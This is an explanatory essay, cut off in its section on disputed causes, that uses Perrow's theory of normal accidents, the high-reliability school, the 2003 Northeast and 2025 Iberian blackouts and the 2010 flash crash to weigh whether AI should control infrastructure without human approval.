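# The 2003 blackout, the 2010 flash crash and "Normal Accidents" as evidence about AI control of infrastructure

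## Perrow's theory of accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

Power grids, stock exchanges and other critical infrastructure have relied on automatic equipment for decades. People now disagree about whether an AI system should be allowed to act on such infrastructure without a person's approval (autonomous control) or should only advise a person who then decides. AI has only a short record of controlling infrastructure, so both sides argue from older failures. They cite the blackout that spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario in August 2003, the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, and *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999) by the American sociologist Charles Perrow. *Normal Accidents* argues that certain systems are bound to have serious accidents however well people run them.

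### How one loss becomes many

In a cascading failure, the loss of one part overloads or disturbs others, which then fail too. Suppose a city draws 280 units of power through four equal lines. Each line carries 70 units and can carry 100. If a tree brings down one line, the other three immediately carry about 93 each, and no customer notices. If a second line fails, the remaining two have to carry 140 each, so they also fail and the city loses power.

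The margin depends on how hard the operators run the lines. Above 75 units per line, a single loss is enough, because three lines can carry only 300 between them. There is also a way out after the second loss. If someone, or some device, cuts off customers who draw 80 of the 280 units, the last two lines survive at their limit. Engineers call this load shedding, and it works only if it happens before the lines fail. (Real current does not divide equally among lines, which makes the sums harder but leaves the pattern alone.)

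After the first loss, the service still looks perfect, even though the safety margin is gone. A brittle system works well under expected conditions but fails badly outside them, so good everyday performance is poor evidence that a system is not brittle.

Now suppose each of the four lines has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, independently of the rest. The chance that two or more fail on the same day is about 0.06 per cent. Suppose there is also a 0.5 per cent chance that a common fault, such as a wrong setting copied to every line's protective equipment, takes out all four together. This is about eight times as likely as two or more independent failures. Engineers call it a common-mode failure, in which many parts fail at once, or in the same way, because they share a design, a setting or a cause. Adding a fifth line with the same setting would not make it less likely.

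### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow came to the subject through a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He started by assuming that anything can fail, whether design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or surroundings. Designers know this, so they add backups. But sometimes two or more small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw, and the backups don't help.

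Perrow called the property that makes this possible "interactive complexity". In a system with this property, parts can affect one another in ways operators neither expect nor readily see. It tends to arise where unrelated parts sit close together, where one component serves several subsystems, or where operators have to infer the state of the plant from indirect readings. One of his examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash was where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then past a shaft seal into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The ship's designers had not intended the cargo and the engine to interact. Complexity in this sense is different from size or sophistication. Perrow classed F-16 production as linear, meaning that its steps interact in expected and visible ways, and universities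 as complex.

Perrow calls a process tightly coupled when its steps follow one another quickly, with little slack and few chances to pause or make substitutions. The steps must come in a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. Designers must build in any buffers beforehand, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them.

Complexity causes unexpected failures and hides their causes, and tight coupling leaves too little time to find them. Perrow called the result a normal accident, or system accident, and argued that it is inevitable in systems with both properties. He distinguished it from the far more common component failure accident, in which one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a foreseeable sequence. A dam that bursts because its wall was weak is a component failure accident, regardless of how many people die.

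Perrow used the two properties as the axes of a chart and placed familiar systems on it.

| | Mostly linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Power grids, dams, rail and marine transport, airways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Universities, mining, research firms, welfare agencies |

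Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but linear. The coupling is tight because electricity can rarely be stored at a reasonable cost, as Brown (2018) points out in *Keeping the Lights On*, so producers have to generate it at the moment customers use it. Perrow claimed that accidents were inevitable only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Anyone who quotes him against automating the grid therefore has to argue that he misclassified it, that it has become more complex since 1984, or that AI would make it more complex.

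Perrow said that his chart of interactions and coupling shows differences of degree, and that even the most linear system has one source of complex interactions, its environment, which affects many parts at once. The differences he had in mind were small. According to a chapter-by-chapter *Book Review* for an Ohio University course, the systems most prone to system accidents have perhaps 90 per cent linear interactions instead of 99. Stock markets are not on the chart. Perrow extended the theory to banking and finance later, in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001).

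Perrow's model case was Three Mile Island. On 28 March 1979, two pumps in the plant's secondary cooling system stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and set off a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but they pushed against valves that a maintenance crew had left closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have revealed this. The reactor overheated and shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated that it had closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. All this took thirteen seconds. Cooling water drained through the open valve for well over two hours, and the operators, following their training, made matters worse by cutting back the emergency water supply. More than half of the core melted. Perrow noted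 that three of the four failures had happened before and that the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. The presidential commission on the accident put the main blame on the operators. Perrow thought this unfair, because the right action became obvious only once investigators knew what had happened.

### The dilemma of control

Perrow argued that organisations running complex, tightly coupled systems need central and local authority at the same time, a conclusion that bears directly on automation. In a tightly coupled system, disturbances spread fast and only people at the centre can see the whole system, so operators must immediately follow central orders or the manual. In a complex system, nobody at the centre can foresee the unusual interactions, so the people closest to them need freedom to diagnose problems and depart from the manual. Perrow and his collaborators repeatedly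 tried to reconcile these needs but, in his words, "could not find a way to have both". He added that designers and managers like central power anyway, and that risky systems usually err towards centralisation.

Perrow also saw that the demand for speed leads to automation. In his chapter on space missions, he described an engineering view that people close to a disturbance cannot act quickly enough, or with enough understanding, so designers should hand as many human tasks as possible to machines. His theory gives little reason to object to this when a system is tightly coupled but linear, because there is little need for local improvisation. The objection becomes stronger as the system becomes more complex. Whether his theory supports or opposes fast automatic control of a grid therefore depends largely on where the grid belongs on his chart of complexity and coupling.

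Perrow distrusted the obvious remedy for such accidents, more safety equipment, because each device is one more part that can fail or interact with others. In 1966 the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan suffered a partial meltdown after a piece of zirconium, which the builders had added as a safety feature and left off the blueprints, broke loose and blocked the coolant. In another of his examples, a safeguard in the American missile warning system caused a false alarm. To confirm that the line was working, the system continually sent command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A 46-cent chip failed and the zero became a 2. Bomber crews started their engines before staff established, within three minutes, that no attack was under way.

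People also offset the safety a device adds by running the system harder. *Normal Accidents* (1985), a review of Perrow's book in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, highlights his argument that technical improvements in shipping had mostly let owners push for more output. In the four-line example, a utility would do this by building a fifth line and then selling enough extra power to fill it.

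Perrow argued that society should abandon, scale back or redesign complex, tightly coupled systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. He wanted to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, partly because their victims would include bystanders and future generations who had no say. The law review fairly called his economics vague, because he conceded that the cost of closing the nuclear industry would be serious but did little to estimate it. For other systems, he favoured making owners pay for accidents, moving hazards away from cities, and loosening the coupling. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he most emphasised modular design, which divides a system so that a failure in one module stays there.

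### What "inevitable" leaves out

Perrow wrote that "normal" is "not a statement of frequency", and gave the example that it is normal for us to die, but we only do it once. This makes his central claim, that accidents are inevitable in such systems, hard to use. A system with a one in ten chance of a major accident each year has a 65 per cent chance of at least one within a decade. At one in ten thousand a year, the chance over fifty years is 0.5 per cent. Both systems would eventually have an accident if they ran for ever, but only the first should worry a regulator. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) discusses the work of Shrivastava and colleagues, who concluded that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes", since the wait for an accident may exceed the system's working life.

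The book's closest figure to a rate of system accidents is for American nuclear plants, which filed about 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow guessed that a tenth of these described accidents as he defined them, and that 5 to 10 per cent of those were system accidents. That makes about 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of them harmless to the public. The estimate is Perrow's own and covers only one industry.

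The theory's other weakness is measurement. Perrow placed systems on the chart by judgement, and not always consistently. His 2001 article lists marine transport among the complex, tightly coupled systems to which the theory applies, but it is on the linear side of the chart. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker tried to measure complexity and coupling at oil refineries, and Perrow welcomed their results as support. But Berniker told him that the largest and most complex refineries in the sample also appeared to be the oldest, at about 70 years, so age or size could partly explain a high accident count there.

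Perrow accepted at least one result that went against the more pessimistic uses of his theory. When the date changed to 2000, many computers failed, but the failures stayed isolated. He thought this was partly because of repairs made beforehand and partly because the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had supposed.

### The high-reliability school

From the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, instead studied organisations that could have failed disastrously but hadn't, according to a chapter of *Organizing for Reliability*. Their cases included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the management of an electricity grid. Roberts proposed calling an organisation "high-reliability" if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not.

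The researchers found constant training, systematic learning from near misses, generous redundancy, and leaders who ranked safety alongside performance. They also thought the organisations they studied had combined central control with local decision-making, which Perrow considered incompatible. The centre set common goals and habits, and in an emergency whoever was closest to the trouble made the decisions. If the researchers were right, good management can solve Perrow's dilemma.

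Perrow's reply leaned heavily on the political scientist Scott Sagan. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan compared how well the two theories explained accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. By Perrow's account, he found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and the organisations learned the wrong lessons or none, because they had their own interests to protect. Sagan later argued that redundancy can do more harm than good. His nuclear cases are strong evidence that an excellent safety record may conceal luck. They do not quite settle the dispute, because most are near misses, and a defender of the Berkeley view can answer that something stopped them from becoming disasters.

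Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), engineers who accepted neither side, made a sharper criticism in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argued that the Berkeley cases were never complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart so that there is time to correct a mistake before it causes harm. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone its flights. La Porte and Paula Consolini had described organisations whose staff "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. On this reading, the safe systems are safe because they lack the complexity and tight coupling that Perrow blamed for accidents.

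Dulac and colleagues also criticized Perrow's pessimism. They said that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, when designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system, add interlocks or provide protection that works whatever caused the accident, as lifeboats do. This criticism goes too far, because Perrow did recommend simpler and more loosely coupled designs. But it does weaken his claim that accidents are inevitable. If designers can reduce a system's complexity or coupling enough, the accident was inevitable only in the original design.

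Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two schools by considering how organisations change over time. An organisation may run a dangerous system well for years while its staff slowly depart from written procedure in small, sensible ways. Then an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again, and they can't. On this account, a grid operator's long record of good service would be real but a poor guide to how it would perform in such an emergency.

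### Accidents that Perrow ruled out

Perrow refused to apply his theory to many of the disasters that others suggested as examples. The best-known is the 2008 financial crisis, which some sociologists explained as a normal accident. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), Perrow agreed that finance was complex and tightly coupled, but blamed the crisis on powerful people who knew the risks they were imposing on their firms, their clients and the public. He argued that the structure of finance made deception easier and spread the damage further.

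Perrow ruled out Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and Fukushima as normal accidents on similar grounds. He wrote in *Getting to Catastrophe* that a normal accident requires everyone to be trying very hard to play safe. Fukushima's owner had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

This strictness keeps the theory from excusing negligent managers, but it also means that fewer accidents count as evidence for it. Inquiries nearly always find that somebody neglected something, and Perrow complained that investigators blame whatever faults they discover without checking how many plants have the same faults and no accident. Anyone who calls a disaster a normal accident has to show that it would have happened even to careful people. The 2003 blackout might not have passed Perrow's test. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), he attributed it to a concentrated electricity industry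 that managed its grid so poorly that power lines sagged into trees.

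## The 2003 Northeast blackout

A few minutes after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. They had been using a total of 61,800 megawatts (MW). Power did not return to some parts of the United States for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) is the main account of the event. It was published by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, a joint inquiry set up by the two governments.

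The blackout had a slow stage and a fast stage, which support different lessons about automation. For nearly two hours, software, power lines and communication failed one after another in northern Ohio, slowly enough that someone could have intervened. Then automatic equipment disconnected most of the region in about seven minutes.

### The slow failure in Ohio

FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, began the afternoon with little sign of trouble. An investigator recalled in a lecture at Texas A&M (2025) that few people had thought the system was close to catastrophe, and the industry's summer assessment had not listed Ohio as an area of particular concern. A generating unit near Cleveland shut down unexpectedly at 13:31, but the Task Force's modelling showed that until 15:05 the grid could still have lost any one line or generator and stayed within its emergency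 limits.

FirstEnergy's operators relied on software that collected measurements from the grid and sounded an alarm when a line disconnected or a voltage left its normal range. At 14:14 the alarm program stalled. FirstEnergy had no system to report that the alarms had stopped, so the lack of alarms suggested that the grid was normal. Unprocessed events piled up, and at 14:41 the server running the alarms failed. A backup server took over automatically, but it received the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh, instead of the normal one to three seconds.

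The failures automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Its diagnostics showed everything running, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff had not told the operators about the failures and did not check with them that the alarms were working again.

GE Energy, which made the software, took about eight weeks to find the fault. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*, two processes in the alarm program shared a data structure, and a coding error let both write to it at once. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the timing of the two processes. For example, if two clerks both read a total of 10, each add 1 and each write down 11, one addition is lost. In Ohio, the simultaneous writes corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an infinite loop. The error could occur only within a window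 of milliseconds, and GE's engineers reproduced it by adding delays to the code.

A GE manager doubted that more testing would have found the fault, and said the software had run for more than three million hours without it appearing. But more than 100 utilities used the software, and 100 utilities running it around the clock would reach that total in about three and a half years. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, thought the industry could do better and complained that makers of critical systems ignored a large body of research on building reliable software.

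While the alarms were frozen, FirstEnergy lost three of the 345-kilovolt lines that carried power towards Cleveland. It lost a fourth, Sammis-Star, 24 minutes later for a different reason.

| Time | Line | Load as a share of emergency rating | Why it disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% | Contact with a tree |
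| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton | 93% | Contact with a tree |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star | About 120% | A relay responded to heavy load as if to a distant fault |

None of the first three lines to fail had reached its emergency rating, the load a line can carry for a limited time without sagging too low or suffering damage. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space it should have kept clear. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's reliability body, ran its own investigation and concluded in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* that these were common-mode failures, meaning that they shared a cause. In calm weather, with the trees cut back, three such lines would hardly ever fail by chance within about half an hour.

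The shared cause also undermined the rule meant to keep the grid safe. After losing a line, an operator had 30 minutes to return the system to a state in which it could survive another loss. The second line failed after 26 minutes, so even with working alarms, FirstEnergy could have met the deadline and still been too late.

A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), should have provided a second check. It used a state estimator, a program that calculates the condition of a whole network from incomplete measurements. But the program lacked up-to-date information about a line that a brush fire had disconnected elsewhere in Ohio, so it could not produce a valid result. MISO's staff got it working at 15:41, just as the third line was failing.

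The operators' remaining source of warnings was the telephone. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. American Electric Power called again at 15:19 and got a similar answer. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant reported voltage swings three times in little more than ten minutes, and one FirstEnergy operator suggested that it was "somebody else's problem". Yet FirstEnergy's computers were still collecting accurate data and passing them to its neighbours. The operators could have found the lines that were out of service on their own screens if they had known to look.

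Starting at 15:39, sixteen lower-voltage lines overloaded and failed. The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57, about 2.4 per cent of the load the region later lost, could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to shed load when voltage fell, could disconnect few customers by remote control, and never tried to shed load manually. At around 15:45 its shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but the company shed no load in the next twenty minutes.

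### Seven minutes across the Northeast

The fast stage began with a protective relay, a device that measures current and voltage on a power line and opens the line's breakers when it detects what looks like a fault. A short circuit gives current an easy path, so the current jumps and the voltage drops. The relay divides voltage by current to get the apparent impedance, in ohms. Because every kilometre of line adds a known amount of impedance, this figure indicates how far away the fault is. If each kilometre adds half an ohm, a reading of 20 ohms suggests a fault about 40 kilometres away.

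Engineers give such a relay several zones. In zone 1, it responds immediately to faults on most of its own line. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the end of the line and normally has a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line as a backup in case equipment closer to a distant fault fails, and it waits a second or two to let that equipment act first. To cover distant faults, zone 3 has to respond to higher impedance readings, which are closer to what an extremely heavy load produces.

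At 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star line was carrying about 120 per cent of its rated current, and the voltage at the Star substation was about 91 per cent of normal. Dividing 0.91 by 1.2 gives 0.76, so the impedance figure was roughly a quarter lower than it would have been on a fully loaded line at normal voltage. That was low enough to fall within zone 3, so the relay disconnected the line, as its settings required, even though the line had no fault.

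This cut the last main route into northern Ohio from the south-east and pushed more current onto other lines. In less than five minutes, zone 3 relays, and zone 2 relays that engineers had set to behave the same way, disconnected another thirteen important lines. Again, every relay acted according to its settings. The Task Force called these relays the common mode of failure that sped up the blackout's spread.

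As northern Ohio and eastern Michigan lost their other connections, the power to supply them surged the long way around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan reached 3,700 MW at 16:10:39 and reversed direction about a second later. Relays disconnected lines along the route, and generators shut down to prevent damage. By 16:13 the grid had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants.

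Slower relays might have changed the outcome. The Task Force pointed out that an overloaded line can keep working until it heats up, sags and touches something, and one of the smaller Ohio lines had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating. It thought that without the quick disconnections operators might have had between 15 minutes and an hour to recognise the problem and shed load, but said that even sophisticated modelling could not predict the delay. FirstEnergy's inaction over the previous 20 minutes makes it doubtful that its operators would have used the time well, though automatic load shedding would not have depended on them.

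### Competing explanations

A software bug contributed greatly to the blackout by hiding the loss of the lines from the operators responsible for them. But the bug alone does not explain the blackout, because it did not cause any line to fail and the operators had several other chances to discover the problem.

NERC named nine causes of the blackout. It counted the decisions behind events such as the alarm processor failing or a tree touching a line, not the events themselves. Among the causes were that FirstEnergy had no way of detecting an alarm failure, that its computer staff had no procedure for telling operators about one, that it had not kept trees clear of its lines, and that MISO was using out-of-date information to monitor the grid in real time. NERC held that each of the nine was necessary for the blackout and that together they were sufficient.

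By that test the alarm failure should count as a cause, since a working alarm could also have broken the chain. NERC's refusal to count it is a reasonable judgement about responsibility, because all software can fail and a routine check that the alarms were running would have been a modest precaution. NERC's claim that all nine causes were necessary is less convincing. One was that two regional coordinators had no procedure for discussing an overload that one of them noticed only at 15:48, when 18 minutes remained and FirstEnergy had few ways to shed load quickly.

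Others looked for the neglect in public policy. In *Establishing Public Policy as a Primary Cause of Engineering Failure*, Christopher Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, asked whether deregulation was to blame. A common argument is that competition sent too much power over long distances, through lines that utilities had built for local use. The evidence from 14 August is against this. Jeff Dagle, an engineer at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, listed heavy long-distance transfers among the things that did not cause the blackout, in *What every power system engineer needs to know about August 10, 1996*, which covers both the 1996 and 2003 blackouts. Deregulation may still have discouraged spending on maintenance and equipment.

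The relays' behavior supports a more worrying reading for automation. They worked well when a line had a real fault but badly when the whole grid was under strain, a clear case of brittleness. Another example was an automatic scheme in New Brunswick, which engineers had designed for the loss of the line to New England. It shut down 380 MW of generation during the power surge even though that line was still working. But relays also prevented expensive damage and, without an operator's order, cut the failing region off from the rest of the eastern grid, which stayed on.

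Still others concluded that the grid had too little automation. In Scientific American's *Preventing Blackouts* (2007), Amin and Schewe used the blackout to argue for a "self-healing" grid that would operate "more like a fighter plane", flown largely by autonomous systems, with people able to take over if necessary. Sensors would monitor every component, and computers would simulate possible failures and suggest remedies for operators to approve. If a failure happened anyway, the grid would break itself into islands, each able to operate on its own. With such a grid in 2003, they wrote, customers might have noticed at most a flicker of the lights.

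That is too optimistic. Amin and Schewe described lines sagging under high current, but the first line was carrying less than half its rated load when it touched an overgrown tree, and it is not obvious what their sensors would have detected hours earlier. Rerouting also had limits, since the Task Force found that once the second line had failed, only substantial load shedding around Cleveland could have relieved the overload. The Task Force also simulated schemes that would split the grid at chosen points to stop a surge, and concluded that they would have been ineffective that day.

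The case for automatic load shedding is better. Some utilities elsewhere already had equipment that cut off blocks of customers when the local voltage fell too low, and the Task Force thought that similar equipment in Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. Such equipment is typically set to act at 89 to 92 per cent of normal voltage. The voltage at Star was about 91 per cent just before Sammis-Star disconnected, so equipment set to 92 per cent would probably have acted in time, but a setting of 89 per cent would have been too low.

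Another type of automatic load shedding, which responds to falling frequency, did operate during the blackout. Frequency falls when customers use more power than generators produce. New England shed about 1,100 MW, and most of the region kept its power. New York shed more than 10,600 MW and Ontario 7,800 MW, but most of both lost power. The fast shedding helped to save New England only because the region had been outside the direct path of the first large surge and had enough generation for its remaining customers.

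### Was it a normal accident?

Parts of the blackout fit Perrow's definition of a normal accident, because failures interacted unexpectedly. Switching to a backup server, a sensible precaution, transferred the fault to the backup. MISO's model stopped working on the same afternoon as FirstEnergy's alarms, for an unrelated reason. In the fast stage, relays that each protected an individual line together brought down the network. The Task Force found that nobody had coordinated, or intended to coordinate, the protection settings across the Northeast to limit a cascading failure. This suggests that a grid full of software and relays has more interactive complexity than Perrow assigned to power grids in his chart.

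Other parts of the blackout fit Perrow's theory poorly. Trees growing into power lines are a familiar hazard, and grid engineers plan for current to shift from a failed line to its neighbours. Even the relay problem was known, and many regions had already stopped using zone 3 relays on high-voltage lines because a heavy load could set them off. These facts support Perrow's own view that the problem was poor management.

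Perrow's own warning about faults that other plants share without having accidents complicates that verdict. FirstEnergy cleared its trees on a five-year cycle, and a study for the Task Force found its practices about average for the industry. Its control room, however, was weaker than many others because it lacked the usual wall display of the network. Overall, the slow stage was mostly a set of preventable component failures, while the fast stage came closer to a normal accident.

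### What changed, and the Iberian blackout of 2025

GE sent all its customers a fix for the software. The larger reform was the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which let NERC replace voluntary reliability standards with mandatory ones. In the decade after the blackout, utilities spent billions of dollars on computers, training and tree clearance, according to Insurance Journal (2013). They also began to install synchrophasors, instruments that report the state of the grid several times a second.

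The basic test in NERC's later relay standard requires that a relay not disconnect a line loaded to 150 per cent of its rating when voltage is at 85 per cent of normal. A relay set to meet that test would not have disconnected Sammis-Star at 16:05:57.

These reforms did not remove the underlying weaknesses. In September 2011 a blackout cut power to 2.7 million people in southern California and Arizona. NERC found that operators had again been running a system that could not withstand the loss of one more component, without clearly understanding its condition.

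A much larger failure came on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in about 90 seconds. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that it affected more than 50 million people. The voltage in Spain rose too high, whereas in Ohio it had been too low. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, called this the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

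Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. Shortly after noon, operators in Spain and France damped two episodes of power swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also left lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose.

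At 12:32 large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so they absorbed less just when the grid needed them to absorb more. Several conventional plants were also providing less voltage support than the rules required. Shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped, but operators had to switch them on manually. About 42 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was still disconnected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect it.

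Automatic protection then made matters worse. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, and the grid lost 355 MW of generation. About 20 seconds later it lost another 1,655 MW in quick succession. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and set off more disconnections. The relays in Ohio had followed their settings, which were lawful, but the panel found that some generators in Spain had protection that acted below the voltage the rules specified, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

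Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries but failed to stop the collapse. Engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, not for excessive voltage. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reports that the Spanish government's inquiry found load shedding may have contributed to the surge. Load shedding, which could have saved Ohio, may therefore have done harm in Spain. Other protective devices contained the failure by separating Spain from France, and T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* credits them with keeping it from spreading deeper into Europe.

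The ENTSO-E panel recommended that grid operators automate the shunt reactors and generators to respond directly to voltage wherever possible. It also recommended that operators check generators' protection settings, investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, and redesign emergency schemes to handle fast voltage changes.

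## The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4 per cent on the day, fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Most of the programs involved did what their owners had designed them to do, and nothing like FirstEnergy's frozen alarms or overgrown trees caused the fall.

The standard account comes from staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading in the United States, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists their preliminary findings of 18 May 2010 and their main joint report of 30 September.

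### The E-Mini market

The crash started in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades on the Chicago exchange CME. Each contract is worth $50 times the index. With the index at 1,100, one contract represents $55,000 of shares, and its holder loses $50 if the index falls one point. Buyers and sellers settle in cash, so no shares change hands. A fund that owns billions of dollars of shares can protect itself by selling E-Minis, because when prices fall it gains on the contracts what it loses on the shares.

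Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so market makers trade with both, offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. They earn the difference and try never to hold much. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price far. Suppose buy orders for 500 index futures contracts are waiting at each price, and prices are a quarter of a point apart. A sale of 400 contracts leaves the best buying price unchanged, while a sale of 2,000 fills all the orders at four prices and lowers the best buying price by a full point. If most buyers cancel their orders, the same sale lowers it much further.

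Nobody in the E-Mini market had a duty to keep offering prices. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs make very large numbers of rapid trades and hold positions only briefly, offered many of the prices by choice. In the three days before the crash, about 15 high-frequency trading accounts made roughly a third of trades by volume.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous all day. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes. Once in the previous twelve months, the company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using people as well as programs that took price and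 time into account.

High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-Minis and immediately sold the matching shares, or units of a fund that tracks the index, which carried the selling from Chicago into the stock market. Then the high-frequency traders began to sell what they had bought. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators compared this to hot potato. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left, under 1 per cent of the number that morning.

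At 2:45:28 CME's computers halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. The exchange's "stop logic" triggers such a halt when the orders about to execute would move the price by more than six index points. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders could execute. Trading resumed with an auction like the one that opens each day, and prices steadied and began to rise.

Many individual shares had yet to reach their lowest prices. Market makers had their own automatic checks, which paused their trading programs when prices moved too far. Staff then had to decide whether it was safe to go on, and many widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or withdrew. Sell orders kept arriving, including small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a share falls to a chosen price. For some of these orders, the only bids left were stub quotes, absurdly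 low prices that market makers posted to satisfy a rule and did not expect to trade at. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. By 3:08 the E-Mini was nearly back to where it had been before the drop. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices 60 per cent or more above or below those at 2:40.

Later accounts get some of the figures wrong. SIFMA (2020), the American securities industry's trade body, said that over 20,000 stocks and funds traded 60 per cent away from their earlier prices. The regulators had counted over 20,000 trades, in just over 300 securities. SIFMA also repeated the popular claim that the crash briefly erased "around $1 trillion". American shares were then worth about $14 trillion, so the sudden fall of 5 or 6 per cent comes to $700 billion to $840 billion. Counting from the previous day's close gives more than $1.2 trillion, but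 much of that fall came before the crash. It is safer to say that the crash erased hundreds of billions of dollars for a few minutes.

### How volume fed the selling

The program's designers used trading volume to judge how much selling the market could absorb. This is sensible on an ordinary day, because heavy trading usually means many willing buyers. But on 6 May, much of the trading was between firms that wanted to get rid of the same contracts.

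Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute. The program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, so it starts by selling 900. Fast traders buy these and resell them. If each contract changes hands six times in that minute, counting the first sale, the program's selling adds 5,400 to the volume. In the next minute, the program sells 9 per cent of 15,400. The table compares this with a market in which each contract changes hands 15 times.

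| Minute | Program sells (6 trades per contract) | Total volume | Program sells (15 trades per contract) | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 15,400 | 900 | 23,500 |
| 2 | 1,386 | 18,316 | 2,115 | 41,725 |
| 3 | 1,648 | 19,890 | 3,755 | 66,329 |

With six trades per contract, the program's sales level off at just under 2,000 a minute, but with 15 they grow until the program runs out of contracts or somebody stops it. The threshold is about 11 trades per contract, because 9 per cent of 11 is roughly one, so each contract sold leads the program to sell another a minute later. A rule with a price limit would have slowed the program as the market fell, which would have broken the loop.

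The strength of the loop that day is uncertain because nobody has published how often each contract changed hands, but the trading volume is consistent with such a loop. If 75,000 contracts were less than 9 per cent of trading over twenty minutes, the market traded at least 42,000 contracts a minute, about seven times the average of the three preceding days.

### The dispute over causes

The regulators concluded that the large sale triggered the fall in a market already short of buyers, and that the interaction of automatic programs turned it into a crash. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit". But Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that several market participants did not believe the sale, which the press had traced to the fund manager Waddell & Reed, caused the crash.

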